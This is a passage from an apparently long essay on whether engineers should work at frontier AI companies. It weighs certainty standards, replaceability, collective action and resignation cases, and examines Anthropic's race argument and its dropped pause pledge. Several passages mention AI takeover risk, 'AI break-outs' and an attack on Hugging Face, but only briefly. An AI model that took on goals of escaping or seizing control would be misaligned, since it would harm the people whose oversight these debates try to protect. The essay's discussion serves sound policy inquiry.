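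Thomas didn't say how large the harm or the benefit would be. "Immensely harmful" suggests that the harm could be larger, though preventing extinction would also be an immense good. His belief that the work reduces risk on net may already account for both sizes, but nobody else can check it without knowing his assumptions.

The limit of three is also generous. If his work makes no difference in 15 of the 75 percentage points, the harm has to be less than 2.4 times the good. His estimate also seems to be about the effect of his work on the world rather than its net impact. So even if the job passes this test, he might do more good elsewhere.

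Thomas thinks capabilities work at other AI companies is probably quite bad for the world. So he accepts the comparison for most of the industry but rejects it for his own employer, without being certain in either case. He and Samin disagree about Anthropic's effect on the world, and they could still disagree about that even if they agreed on how confident a developer needs to be.

### Why nobody can meet the certainty standard

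The most obvious objection to demanding certainty is that no work could meet that standard, including safety work. In the forum discussion *Why does (any particular) AI safety work reduce s-risks*, MichaelStJules (2021) asked whether safety research could backfire by increasing s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. An AI that wiped out humanity might have no reason to create conscious beings, whereas an AI with goals closer to human ones might lead to vast numbers of them, some of whom could suffer. He added that people can't be certain they are making AI safer.

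Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who posts there as steve2152, found this too pessimistic. He imagined two equally skilled teams given an hour with the rulebook of a complicated new board game. One team studies it and plans, while the other throws it away and watches television. Byrnes would bet on the first team to win, even though it has no proof that its ideas will work and some might backfire.

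Byrnes also compared safety researchers to a firefighter who keeps aiming a hose at a burning wall even though anything could happen if the wall gets wet. He argued that people should go ahead with a project that has a clear, specific and strong benefit unless they can find a danger that is comparably clear, specific and strong, and that they have a duty to look hard for one.

This is a good reply to a demand for certainty, but it doesn't help someone who builds more powerful models. A firefighter knows not to pour water on burning oil, because it spreads the flames. Capabilities work looks more like pouring water on burning oil, since critics can point to a specific way it does harm, by leaving less time to make AI safe. Byrnes was defending safety research, and he disclosed a conflict of interest. MichaelStJules had asked whether almost every reasonable and informed person would think a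 given trade-off was good. That is a high bar, but it is lower than certainty, and some projects could meet it.

### Abstaining is not neutral

Stopping work on AI has uncertain effects too, so a developer who can't be certain of doing good can't assume that she would avoid harm by stopping. Her replacement might be more or less careful than she was. Her project might also slow down, and it might have been making models safer.

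If Coxon had demanded certainty that resigning would do good, he would have had to stay at Anthropic. According to Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026), he had moved from training models to researching how to make them safer only a week before he left, so Anthropic lost a safety researcher, though a very new one. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reported that his resignation post drew more than 125 million views. The post set off a public argument about how fast AI should develop. That argument may well do more good than his research would have done, but he couldn't have been certain of it when he resigned.

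If working on AI might be better or worse than abstaining, developers can't be certain that either choice is the better one. A standard of certainty, applied evenly, would therefore forbid both, although every developer has to do one or the other. It would also forbid campaigning for a global ban, since a ban could backfire by creating a compute overhang.

Lower thresholds have the same problem in a milder form. If a developer needs 95 per cent confidence to work and 95 per cent to abstain, then anyone whose confidence in the work is between 5 and 95 per cent can't do either, including Thomas at 75 per cent. A threshold is therefore useful only with a default for when the evidence isn't strong enough either way. Critics who ask for high confidence take abstention as the default. They may be right to, but they need a better reason for putting the burden of proof on the people who build AI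 than that abstaining can't do any harm.

The certainty standard would also stop people from learning whether their work helps. Carlsmith thought it was plausible that Anthropic was the best place for him, and plausible enough to make getting "more direct data" worthwhile. He intends to leave if he concludes that he made a mistake. This approach is sensible for a job that one can quit, provided the work does little damage in the meantime, but it would be terrible for a superintelligent system, because developers can't correct a mistake after they have lost control.

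### What critics usually ask for

The critics' better reasons for wanting high confidence are that the harm would be irreversible and would fall on other people. Saunders (2024) argued in *Principles for the AGI Race* that nobody should impose significant risks on others without "overwhelming evidence of net benefit". He had spent three years on safety teams at OpenAI and resigned after losing trust in its leadership. He worries more about the consequences of acting than of not acting, and thinks this is the right attitude when a failure would be unrecoverable.

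Saunders's historical example is the Trinity test, the first nuclear explosion. Some scientists had worried that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere and end all life on Earth, but calculations done before the test ruled this out beyond reasonable doubt. Saunders could imagine accepting the test on evidence that strong. He would have opposed it on much weaker evidence, and he thinks even a 1 in 1,000 chance of doom would probably have been too high.

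Even this is not a demand for certainty. Saunders ranks the evidence a developer might offer. Mathematical proof that the risks are impossible would be best, but he thinks it is unattainable for AI because nobody knows how to specify the risks mathematically. A theory good enough to give precise estimates, as in nuclear physics, is probably unattainable too. Below that he puts a safety case (an argument that dangerous behaviour can't happen) that scientists broadly accept and tests support. Extensive tests that look for dangerous abilities and find none rank lower. Patching one dangerous behaviour without understanding its cause ranks much lower still, and "vibes" come last. He considers such patching unacceptably dangerous where the risks are catastrophic.

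Saunders expects that developers won't understand their systems well enough to get the risk so low that it would be acceptable regardless of the benefits, so they will have to weigh the risks against the benefits. Still, evidence can be much stronger than intuition without amounting to proof. A developer who correctly points out that proof is impossible hasn't shown that her own evidence is any good.

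Irreversibility only partly supports the critics. If a job could either cause extinction or prevent it, both results are permanent, and a developer who turns down work that would have saved humanity can't go back and do it later. Irreversibility therefore raises the stakes on both sides and needn't change the ratio between them. A better reason for caution is that abstaining can be temporary. An engineer who stays out this year can join next year, when she knows more, but she can't take back a discovery that has made every later model stronger. This is a good reason to wait when in doubt, though a weaker one if dangerous AI is so close that next year may be too late to help.

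Another kind of reason is that the harm falls on other people. This doesn't make the harm larger or more likely, but many people think it takes more to justify gambling with someone else's life than with one's own.

### From a tenfold margin to a 95 per cent chance

Saunders at first expressed his standard as a margin between benefits and costs. Benefits of 1.1 times the costs would not justify a risky decision, but benefits of ten times the costs might, if the developer was confident that her calculations weren't off by a factor of ten.

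A reader of the essay objected that a tenfold margin would cripple even responsible developers. In the reader's example, an American project has an 8 per cent chance of leading to an AI takeover, and a much more reckless Chinese project has a 50 per cent chance. If the Americans can prevent the Chinese project by going ahead, they cut the risk from 50 to 8 per cent. That is only about a sixfold reduction, so the tenfold margin would still stop them.

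Saunders included the margin in his essay, but in the discussion that followed he said that on reflection he didn't endorse it for percentage points of existential risk. He wanted something more like a 95 per cent chance of doing more good than harm, after allowing for some developer bias. He remained suspicious of anyone who finds that the benefits and risks exactly balance and then releases the system.

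The American project would plausibly meet the new standard if independent experts had checked the 8 and the 50 and were confident that going ahead was the safer choice. But the new standard does more than loosen the old one, because the confidence it requires depends on the sizes of the good and the harm. A 95 per cent standard requires the same confidence whatever those sizes are. With a tenfold margin, p × g has to be at least ten times (1 − p) × h. If the good and the harm are the same size, the developer needs to be 91 per cent confident. If the good is ten times as large as the harm, 50 per cent is enough.

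Thomas would meet the tenfold margin if the possible good from his work were at least three and a third times the possible harm. He could meet the 95 per cent standard only by changing his estimate of 25 per cent. But Saunders was writing mainly about how companies and governments should take high-risk decisions, and he might not hold one employee's choice of job to the same standard.

Because the 95 per cent standard takes no account of size, it also lets through some very bad bets. Consider a project with a 96 per cent chance of lowering the probability of extinction by 1 in a million and a 4 per cent chance of raising it by 50 in a million. It passes, but on average it changes the probability by

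0.96 × (−1) + 0.04 × (+50) = +1.04 in a million.

That is more than 8,000 expected deaths. A developer who wants to use a confidence threshold should therefore also calculate the work's expected value, and require the work to pass both tests.

Another reader suggested dropping the numbers and asking how many people without a conflict of interest had thought carefully about the decision, and how much they agreed. Saunders had already asked for independent review, and this suggestion makes it central. This is more practical because outsiders can find out who reviewed a decision, but they cannot check whether a developer's claim to be 95 per cent confident is justified.

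### Confidence in what?

Coxon also set a very high bar, though for a different belief. He wrote in his resignation post that trying to "speedrun alignment", or rush the work of making AI do what people intend, should require "extraordinary confidence that there are no better trajectories available" (quoted in Financial Express, 2026).

Coxon applies a demanding standard of proof to the comparison between racing and its alternatives. A company must be confident that every other path is worse, but it need not be confident that racing will end well. Suppose a company knew that humanity had an 80 per cent chance of surviving a race and a 90 per cent chance of surviving a coordinated slowdown that was available. Racing would fail Coxon's test despite its fairly good odds. If the company knew instead that racing offered a 30 per cent chance and every alternative offered 10 per cent, racing would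 pass.

Mint reports that Coxon called for more coordination between AI companies and suggested that even a temporary pause in improving capabilities could be necessary. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he worried about what the pressure to win might lead to. So a company that wants to answer him has to show that coordination and a pause would fail or make things worse. Showing that it has behaved well so far, or that nobody can predict the future, isn't enough.

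The strict critics who advise every engineer against these jobs want an "ironclad" procedure for aligning AI, because they believe that without one, research on frontier capabilities brings extinction closer. They come closest to sounding as if they want certainty, but an ironclad procedure is different from an engineer's certainty that her job does good. An engineer who protects models from theft can be fairly confident that she is helping even though no such procedure exists. If one did exist, an engineer could still do harm by building a perfectly obedient system for a dictator.

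These critics also describe refusal as a very strong default, which leaves room for exceptions. They propose testing whether a company can notice that its efforts are failing and then stop scaling up its models until it understands them better. They think every major company fails this test. But a company could pass it without much certainty, as long as it could recognise failure and was willing to act on it.

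### How each side misstates the other

A developer who tells her critics that they want certainty avoids comparing the good her work may do with the harm. Samin's claim that capabilities work at Anthropic does more harm than good could be true even if the odds were only 60 to 40 against the work, so pointing out that nobody can be certain doesn't answer him. An answer would have to address the odds, or how much good and harm are at stake. Coxon attributed such an answer to his former colleagues at Anthropic. He said they believe that nobody else will act responsibly, so they must build the technology themselves. They may be wrong, but that is at least a claim about what would happen if they stopped.

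The fact that nothing is certain doesn't show that a developer's work is likely to do good, because it is equally true of a job with a 5 per cent chance of doing good and one with a 95 per cent chance. A drunk driver isn't certain to hit anyone, but people don't generally excuse him for that reason.

Critics make the opposite mistake when they treat an admission of doubt as an admission of wrongdoing. Giving a 25 per cent estimate doesn't make Thomas's work less safe than that of an engineer who keeps her estimate to herself, and an engineer who claimed to be certain would be harder to believe. If people attack developers for giving honest figures, developers will stop giving them, which will make it harder to debate whether the figures are right.

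Critics can also treat "developers haven't shown that their work does good" as if it meant "their work does harm". Someone who takes abstention as the default needs only the first claim to conclude that developers should stop. But someone who says that abstaining has better results has to estimate what would happen if a developer stopped, and has to defend that estimate just as the developer has to defend hers. Carlsmith tries to make this comparison for Anthropic as a whole by imagining the AI industry with and without the company, and he feels worse about the industry without it.

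## Does it change anything if one person leaves?

An employee can make the same comparison by imagining her company with and without her, and many conclude that it would look much the same. Geoffrey Hinton, whose neural network research helped make tools like ChatGPT possible, said something similar about his career when he left Google in 2023. Fortune (2023) reported that he regretted his life's work but consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have."

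The excuse that someone else would do the same work depends on how replaceable the person is. It is weaker than it sounds for a pioneer like Hinton. Other researchers would probably have made his discoveries eventually, but if they had needed five more years, then he brought AI forward by five years, and people who worry about acceleration would have wanted that time. The excuse is stronger for an engineer at a large company, because the company can advertise her job the week she leaves.

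### Stolen beans and harmless torturers

The philosopher Jonathan Glover (1975), in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, discusses a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if his country did no such research, but points out that someone else will take the job if he refuses. Glover notes that a hired killer could offer the same excuse, and that few people would take it seriously from him. Yet Glover thinks the excuse is very hard to refute for anyone who, like him, judges acts mainly by their consequences.

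People also excuse themselves by saying that their own contribution is too small to matter, and Glover answers with a story. A hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred villagers are eating lunch, and each bandit takes one villager's plate. A week later the bandits come back, but now they have scruples. Each plate holds a hundred beans, and nobody would notice the loss of one, so each bandit takes one bean from every plate. The villagers go just as hungry, although no bandit has noticeably harmed any of them. Glover concludes that if a hundred acts together do a noticeable harm, each act has done a hundredth of it. He calls this the principle of divisibility.

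A small share of a huge harm can still be large. *Making No Difference* (Pomona College, 2019) reports a student's objection that one resident of Los Angeles adds so little to the city's air pollution that even a share above zero hardly proves he does wrong. That may be right about smog, but suppose that AI companies together raise the risk of extinction by one percentage point and that 10,000 people do the work. If they share the added risk equally, each person adds a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, or about 8,000 expected deaths.

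But dividing the total by the number of people can give the wrong answer. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) gives an example in which four people can save a hundred trapped miners by standing on a platform to work a lift. A fifth person could join them, or go elsewhere and save ten other people by herself. If she joins them, her equal share is twenty lives, which looks better than ten. But the other four would have saved every miner without her, so ten people die needlessly. Parfit concludes that she should compare what happens if she acts with what happens if she doesn't. The share of 8,000 deaths therefore overstates what an engineer would prevent by leaving, if her company would hire someone else.

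Parfit also saw a danger in looking only at what each person changes. If two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him, neither shooter makes a difference to whether he dies, but it would be absurd to say that neither does wrong. In another case, a thousand torturers each press a button that makes a thousand victims' pain very slightly worse. No victim can notice the effect of one button, but together the torturers cause severe pain. Parfit's solution in 1984 was that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms no one by itself.

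Thousands of engineers who each make a model slightly stronger resemble Parfit's torturers. But the torturers are all pressing their buttons already, so if one stops, the victims suffer slightly less. If Glover's scientist refuses the job, someone else would be hired instead, so the refusal may not set back the weapons programme at all.

Four years later Parfit changed his mind. In *What We Together Do*, a rough draft, Parfit (1988) wrote that "the mistake was mine" and that nobody ever needs to appeal to what people do together. Someone deciding how to act should choose whatever has the best expected results, given what she has reason to believe about everyone else. Chappell (2020), in *When is inefficacy objectionable*, similarly holds that if everyone else is certain to cause the harm whatever one person does, there is no point in her refusing, and the fault lies with them, not with a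 moral theory that lets her join in.

An engineer is rarely certain that her leaving would change nothing. Kagan (2011) defends the common reply that people who say they make no difference might make one. If a shop orders 25 more chickens whenever it has sold 25, most customers don't affect the order, but each has a one in 25 chance of triggering it. On average, each chicken bought adds one to the shop's orders. Similarly, a company might delay a project only when the team loses its tenth engineer. An engineer who doesn't know how many others will leave can't assume that she won't be the tenth.

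Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, calls the worry that one person's act makes no difference the problem of collective impact. One reply is that a single act might tip the balance, but she has long argued that this reply fails in cases where no single act ever does. Her objection matters less here than it does for smog, because a researcher usually contributes enough that colleagues notice when she stops. Parfit's point that a nuclear engineer may not ignore a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people also applies to an AI engineer, for whom the stakes are higher.

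### How much of her work would someone else do?

Suppose a company refills a vacancy 70 per cent of the time, and the new person is 90 per cent as productive as the one who left. The company can then expect to keep 0.7 × 0.9 = 63 per cent of the leaver's output, so leaving removes the other 37 per cent.

If her work was adding one in a million to the risk of extinction, leaving would remove 37 per cent of that, preventing about 3,000 expected deaths. Replaceability cuts the benefit of leaving to about a third, but she still has a strong reason to go. The benefit would disappear only if the company were certain to replace her with someone just as productive.

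A replacement might also be less careful. Suppose that the engineer argues for precautions that neither her teammates nor a replacement would propose, and that these lower the risk by v in a million. If she stays, she adds 1 − v in a million overall. If she leaves, her possible replacement adds 0.63 in a million on average. Staying is therefore safer than leaving only if v is more than 0.37, which means that her precautions must offset more than 37 per cent of the risk her own work adds.

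That condition is demanding, but it becomes easier to meet as replacement becomes more likely. If an equally good replacement were certain, she would do some good by staying even if her precautions prevented only 1 per cent of the harm. Employees who say that someone else would do their job are therefore partly right. If they are replaceable, a small amount of good done on the side can outweigh the harm of their work, though the work is still harmful.

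80,000 Hours doubts that employees are as replaceable as they think. An applicant who receives an offer has reason to believe she would do the work better than the next candidate, which makes things worse if the work is harmful. High salaries and fast hiring suggest that AI companies are short of talented people, so one more recruit increases the total amount of work done. 80,000 Hours also thinks replaceability is usually too hard to model to be an important factor.

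Replacement is hard to model, but ignoring it means assuming that nobody would take over the job, which is probably wrong. It is better to use a range. If the chance that an engineer is replaced is between 50 and 100 per cent, and her replacement would be 90 per cent as productive, her leaving removes between 10 and 55 per cent of the work she would have done. If her job does only harm, she should leave wherever the figure falls in that range. The exact figure matters only if leaving means giving something up, such as her chance to argue for precautions.

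The shortage may also have eased since August 2024, when the guide described the companies. If AI systems are starting to design and train their successors, as Amodei says, a company can get more work done without hiring anyone, and each engineer will be easier to replace.

These figures are for one company, and the effect on the whole field can be larger or smaller. If the company hires the replacement from a rival, the rival now has a vacancy, and the field makes up its loss only when someone comes in from outside AI. But if the leaver does the same work for a rival, her old employer loses 37 per cent of her output while the field loses hardly anything.

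### What else changes when someone leaves

Glover thinks the best reply to his scientist is to point to the side effects of taking the weapons job. If the scientist refuses, he can look for more useful research, whereas the person who takes the job instead probably wouldn't have chosen his work for its usefulness. Colleagues may think better of weapons research if a respected scientist accepts, and a little worse of it if he refuses on principle. Refusing also lets him campaign against such work without looking like a hypocrite.

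A scientist could also take the job and work as slowly as possible without being sacked. Glover thinks this would be bad for the scientist himself, because it is hard to lie all day at work and stay honest everywhere else. But he admits that side effects don't always favour refusing. If an unknown scientist with a large family and no other prospects refused the job, he might set no example to others and find no better use for his skills.

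Outsiders can also learn something about a company when an employee resigns. People have reason to take her warning seriously if she has just given up a well-paid job to make it. She can speak more freely than before and explain to lawmakers or journalists how the company makes decisions. But her knowledge goes out of date, and she will no longer see the next model before the public does.

When an employee who worries about the danger leaves, those who stay also lose an ally. In an online discussion of *Do you work at an AI lab?*, an appeal to employees to quit, one reader put the chance that AI will kill everyone at over 50 per cent and still advised them to stay. The reader argued that a typical replacement would be almost as good at making models stronger but would care far less about the danger, and that it would be better to stay until many employees could press their bosses for a pause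 together. The appeal's author replied that the time for a pause was now.

One departure may lead to others. Glover calls this kind of process a spiral, and his examples include a currency that people sell because others are selling it. Each worried employee who leaves could make the company less comfortable for the next, until nobody who remains objects to anything. A spiral could also have the opposite effect, if each resignation makes colleagues ask why they are still there. Glover warns that it is often impossible to predict where a spiral will start or how fast it will go, so an employee who resigns in the hope of starting one is guessing.

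### What happened when people did leave

Joseph Rotblat's departure from the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, comes closest to showing the effect of leaving by itself, because hardly anyone heard about it. Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, joined in early 1944 because he feared that Germany would get the bomb first. Late that year he learned that Germany had given up trying to build one, and he went back to Britain. He had agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was going, so his departure didn't set an example for them. The project tested its first bomb about seven months after he left.

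Rotblat had much more influence after he left. In 1957 he helped to found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed disarmament, and he shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with the organisation. Being known for leaving surely helped. But his influence took decades to build, and anyone who thinks AI could seize power within a year can't count on having that long.

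After The New York Times published its interview with him on 1 May 2023, Hinton clarified that he had left Google so that he could discuss the dangers of AI without considering how this would affect the company (Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers*). He thought Google had acted very responsibly. Its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, wished him well and said that Google remained committed to a responsible approach (The Week's *Geoffrey Hinton*). Later in May, Hinton signed the one-sentence statement on extinction risk alongside the chief executives. His fears were in the news again when he won a Nobel Prize in October 2024 (Fortune, 2024).

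But nothing suggests that his departure slowed Google down, and he didn't expect it to. He told Lazarus in an interview for The Spectator that he saw no chance of a pause, because China wouldn't stop if the West did. He was also 75 and near the end of his career, so Google lost less future work than if a younger researcher had left. Few employees could expect the world's press to report why they left.

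The result of two departures from OpenAI in the spring of 2024 is easier to trace. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on forecasting and governance, left in April because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI, although he expected to lose his shares as a result. In May Jan Leike resigned as co-leader of the team working on how to control superintelligent AI, and wrote that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". Within days journalists had published the terms that OpenAI imposed on people who left. The company then dropped the terms and released former employees from them.

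Kokotajlo's refusal clearly mattered here, though the reporting and the leaked documents did too. The change was also easy, because OpenAI could make it alone, gave up almost nothing by making it, and was already embarrassed. On the larger complaint, the results were mixed. OpenAI broke up Leike's team. At the end of May, its board set up a safety and security committee, and the company said in the same announcement that it had begun training its next frontier model. OpenAI lost a safety researcher when Leike left, but he stayed in the field and continued his research at Anthropic.

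In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, published a resignation letter. He wrote that the world was in peril from several connected crises, including AI, and that he had often seen how hard it is to let values govern actions. He planned to study poetry. The letter drew a lot of attention for a few days, but it did not prevent Anthropic from removing a pledge from its safety policy later that month. The company had pledged to halt development if it could not control the risks. According to The Straits Times, it argued that less cautious rivals would dominate if it paused alone.

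Coxon's resignation on 7 September 2026 drew a much bigger response. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) notes that such exits are fairly common, but that this time current employees publicly supported some of what Coxon said. They included Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic. Marks wrote that more senior employees are more concerned, and that developers only have methods that can "nudge" AI systems towards better behaviour.

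Anthropic could easily have dismissed one 27-year-old who had joined that year, but doing so was much harder once its own head of alignment had said "Jacob is correct". Coxon's departure drew attention to the danger, and Hubinger and Marks made his warning more credible because they still worked there. This counts against the idea that everyone who shares Coxon's fears should leave too, since if Hubinger and Marks had already left, the public would have heard only from three former employees.

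A week after Coxon's post, Bilal Chughtai announced that he had left Google DeepMind, where he worked on safety and alignment. He wrote that AI capabilities were improving much faster than anyone's understanding of how to make AI want what people want, and he called on the companies to end the "manic race" (Asianet Newsable). On 23 October, Alex Turner, another former Google DeepMind employee, told a conference that AI had a one-in-three chance of killing humanity within ten years, according to RadarOnline's *Ex-Google Researcher Claims AI Could 'Kill Mankind' in the Next Decade* (2026).

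It is unclear how much Coxon and Chughtai changed by leaving. Amodei published his essay on pacing the frontier five days after Coxon's post, but the attack on Hugging Face, the employees' July letter and OpenAI's August pause in training had given him plenty of reasons to write it before Coxon resigned. Chughtai may well have left even if Coxon had stayed, since he cited the Hugging Face attack among his own reasons for concern. Chughtai's post can't have led Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, to endorse Amodei's essay, because Hassabis endorsed it the day before the post.

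The debate about pace grew louder after the resignations, but no company is known to have cancelled or delayed a model because one of these people left. The day after Coxon's post, OpenAI told reporters that it had started training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

News coverage also gives a distorted picture of what usually happens, because reporters write about people who publish letters. A researcher who quietly moves to a university, telling only her manager why, doesn't make the news, and there may be many more people like her than like Coxon. Including these people would make a typical departure look less dramatic, but it might also reveal benefits that outsiders can't see, such as a project that slipped by two months or a manager who took the next complaint more seriously. To measure the average effect, someone would need to follow everyone who left over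 safety, with or without a public statement, and compare them with similar people who stayed.

Still, a few examples can show what is possible. Coxon was not famous, so an employee doesn't need Hinton's reputation to be heard, but she probably needs good timing. Coxon spoke after a summer of AI break-outs, and while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Kokotajlo's case suggests that an employee who leaves is more likely to change something if she can point to a specific practice that the company could end immediately.

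### What if many people left together?

A company that can replace one engineer may not be able to replace a hundred, so people who leave together can reduce its output by more per person than people who leave one at a time. If half of a 200-person team left at once, and the company could fill only 20 per cent of the vacancies that year with people 90 per cent as productive, it would lose on average 82 per cent of each leaver's output instead of 37 per cent.

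Someone who is right to stay when her colleagues stay may be right to leave if enough of them leave too. Suppose an engineer's precautions prevent half of the harm her work does. In the earlier example, she makes things worse by leaving alone, because half is above the threshold of 37 per cent. If a hundred colleagues leave with her, the threshold rises to 82 per cent and she should leave. Parfit's 1984 book describes a case with the same structure, in which two people get the best result if both change course, the second-best if neither does, and a bad one if only one does. He says that each should ask whether she belongs to a group that could do better by acting together, and that she ought to persuade the group if she can.

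Each employee would want to know that the others would leave too. They could sign a pledge that takes effect only when, say, a hundred people have signed it. Parfit called this a joint conditional agreement and thought people could seldom achieve one. It should be easier inside one company than among millions of strangers, though the organisers would have to recruit people without management finding out too early. Over a thousand AI employees were willing to sign the July letter together, but it did not commit them to giving up their jobs.

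In the discussion of *Do you work at an AI lab?*, the author also proposed a strike, in which employees would refuse to work on capabilities until their company shifted its effort to alignment. A reader objected that strikers would lose their jobs, though a strike might achieve something in a year or two. The author thought a company would not dare to fire expensive researchers in front of the press, and that waiting a year or two might be too late. Unlike people who resign, strikers can return to work if the company agrees to their demand, so they keep their influence and the company has a reason to agree. The author also suggested forming a union. The reader liked the idea but worried that a union might put salaries ahead of existential risk.

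AI employees have already shown that a threat to leave together can work. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to quit unless he came back, and within days he did. But they had unusual advantages, because Microsoft had offered to hire them and they wanted the company to carry on as before, which also protected the value of their shares. People who want a company to stop its most profitable work would probably find fewer colleagues willing to join them and no rival eager to hire them.

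In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to help the US military analyse drone footage with AI, and about a dozen resigned. Their protests led Google not to renew the contract, but the Pentagon continued the project with other contractors, including Palantir.

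## Should a company stop if its rivals will carry on?

AI executives expect that if their own company stopped, its rivals would carry on, as the other contractors did with Project Maven. They usually add that whoever takes over will be less careful. This race argument is a large part of Anthropic's reason for existing. In a statement quoted by Lawfare, the company calls its work "a calculated bet". Anthropic argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers who focus on safety at the frontier than to leave it to developers who don't.

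Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives a further reason for staying near the front. Some dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability, and some safety methods work only on large models, so a company that stayed far behind couldn't study either. Amodei also claims that a careful company improves its rivals, through what he calls a race to the top. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic practice won them over, and says those companies then almost always take more interest in it.

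The argument depends heavily on the assumption that powerful AI is coming regardless of what one company does. If it is coming partly because several companies each fear being beaten to it, then a careful company that joins them is one of the causes.

### What Anthropic promised about stopping

In 2023 Anthropic did not know how hard it would be to make advanced AI safe, so it described what it would do in several cases. If safety turned out to be essentially impossible, it would collect evidence of this and raise the alarm so that the world's institutions could prevent anyone from building dangerous AI. In a slightly less hopeless case, it might work on safety research and "halting AI progress in the meantime". An Anthropic employee wrote in an online discussion that views inside the company averaged out to roughly equal odds across the possibilities.

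Later that year Anthropic adopted a firmer rule in its responsible scaling policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that the danger to the world depends on what all developers do, so if one paused while others trained new models without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this had not happened yet. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

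Anthropic (2026) gave reasons besides its rivals for dropping its promise to pause. It admitted that it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but slower studies did not clearly show that the risk was high. Some of the required safeguards also looked impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cited a RAND report that describes protecting model weights from the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". The difficulty of building safeguards is an odd reason to drop a promise to pause, because the promise mattered most when the company couldn't build them.

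The new policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two cases. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, it will hold back its own until it can show that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also hold back if every competitor at that level has strong safety measures and Anthropic's are weaker. But the policy requires no delay when several companies are close in capability and at least one of them is careless, which is the situation the race argument describes. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still had a separate appendix for these commitments.

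The old pledge was also weaker than it sounded. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary by an Anthropic employee, points out that the company had always reserved the right to revise its key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. In April Anthropic (2026) clarified that the new policy leaves it free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate. The company can therefore still pause if that is the right thing to do, but nobody outside can hold it to that.

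The burden of proof has changed too. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that it should always act as though it might be in one of the bad cases unless it had sufficient evidence that it wasn't. Amodei has since promised to stop if Anthropic comes to believe that nobody can build AI safely, so weak evidence, which used to be a reason for caution, now allows the company to keep building. thezvi complains that Amodei doesn't explain how he would find this out. The discovery could also come too late, because Anthropic itself warned in 2023 that the worst cases might look like good ones until very powerful systems exist.

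### When does a careful company reduce the risk?

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful company has a 30 per cent chance of being the first to build dangerously powerful AI. If it gets there first, the risk of catastrophe is 15 per cent. If one of its rivals does, the risk is 25 per cent. The total risk is then

0.3 × 15 + 0.7 × 25 = 22 per cent.

Without the company, a rival is certain to be first, and the risk is 25 per cent. The company's presence takes 3 percentage points off that total, but it also gives rivals a reason to hurry. The company's entry makes the world safer only if this hurry adds less than 3 points to everyone's risk.

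The margin of 3 points is the company's chance of being first multiplied by how much safer it is than its rivals. If its own risk were 22 per cent instead of 15, the margin would be only 0.9 points. If advanced AI is so hard to control that careful and careless developers would both fail 95 per cent of the time, as some critics believe, the margin is zero. Any executive who thinks his own company is the careful one can also make the race argument, but the leading companies can't all be safer than each other.

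Cutting the risk by those 3 points, from 25 to 22 per cent, takes nearly fifteen months of safety work if each year of work cuts the remaining risk by a tenth, as in the earlier examples. So the company does more harm than good if its presence makes dangerous AI arrive more than about fifteen months sooner, even if it never leads a rival to take less care over safety.

Nobody has measured how much a company like Anthropic speeds up the field, but there is some evidence. Amodei admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Anthropic says it trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but used it only for safety research until the public state of the art was closer. Holding it back makes sense only if the company thought an early release would have made others hurry. While at OpenAI, several of Anthropic's founders had shown that models improve predictably with size, and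 had led the training of GPT-3. Critics argue that this work, followed by founding a rival company, reduced the time left to make AI safe by more than any later safety work could make up for.

On the other side, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's claim that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If so, removing one would directly delay the most advanced models by a few months at most, far less than fifteen months. But the companies may be so close because each is chasing the others, and a company that attracts investors and talent could speed up the field by much more than its own lead.

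The calculation should also include the company's good influence on its rivals. If its example lowers their risk from 25 to 24 per cent, the total falls by another 0.7 points. Anthropic says that its scaling policy prompted similar ones at rival companies, and that these policies helped to shape laws in California and New York. thezvi replies that what Anthropic calls the top is still woefully inadequate. He also points to Amodei's admission that the race to the top works, though less powerfully, for a company in second place. So setting a good example is a much stronger reason for a careful company to exist than for it to try to be first.

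Most of this evidence bears on whether Anthropic should have been founded. Closing it now would not undo GPT-3 or make investors abandon Anthropic's rivals. Carlsmith adds that anyone imagining the industry without Anthropic should also consider what its staff would do instead. If Anthropic closed, some of them would surely join its competitors, which could make those companies more careful, faster, or both. Someone can therefore think that Anthropic should not have been founded but that closing it now would also be a mistake.

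### What competition does to safety

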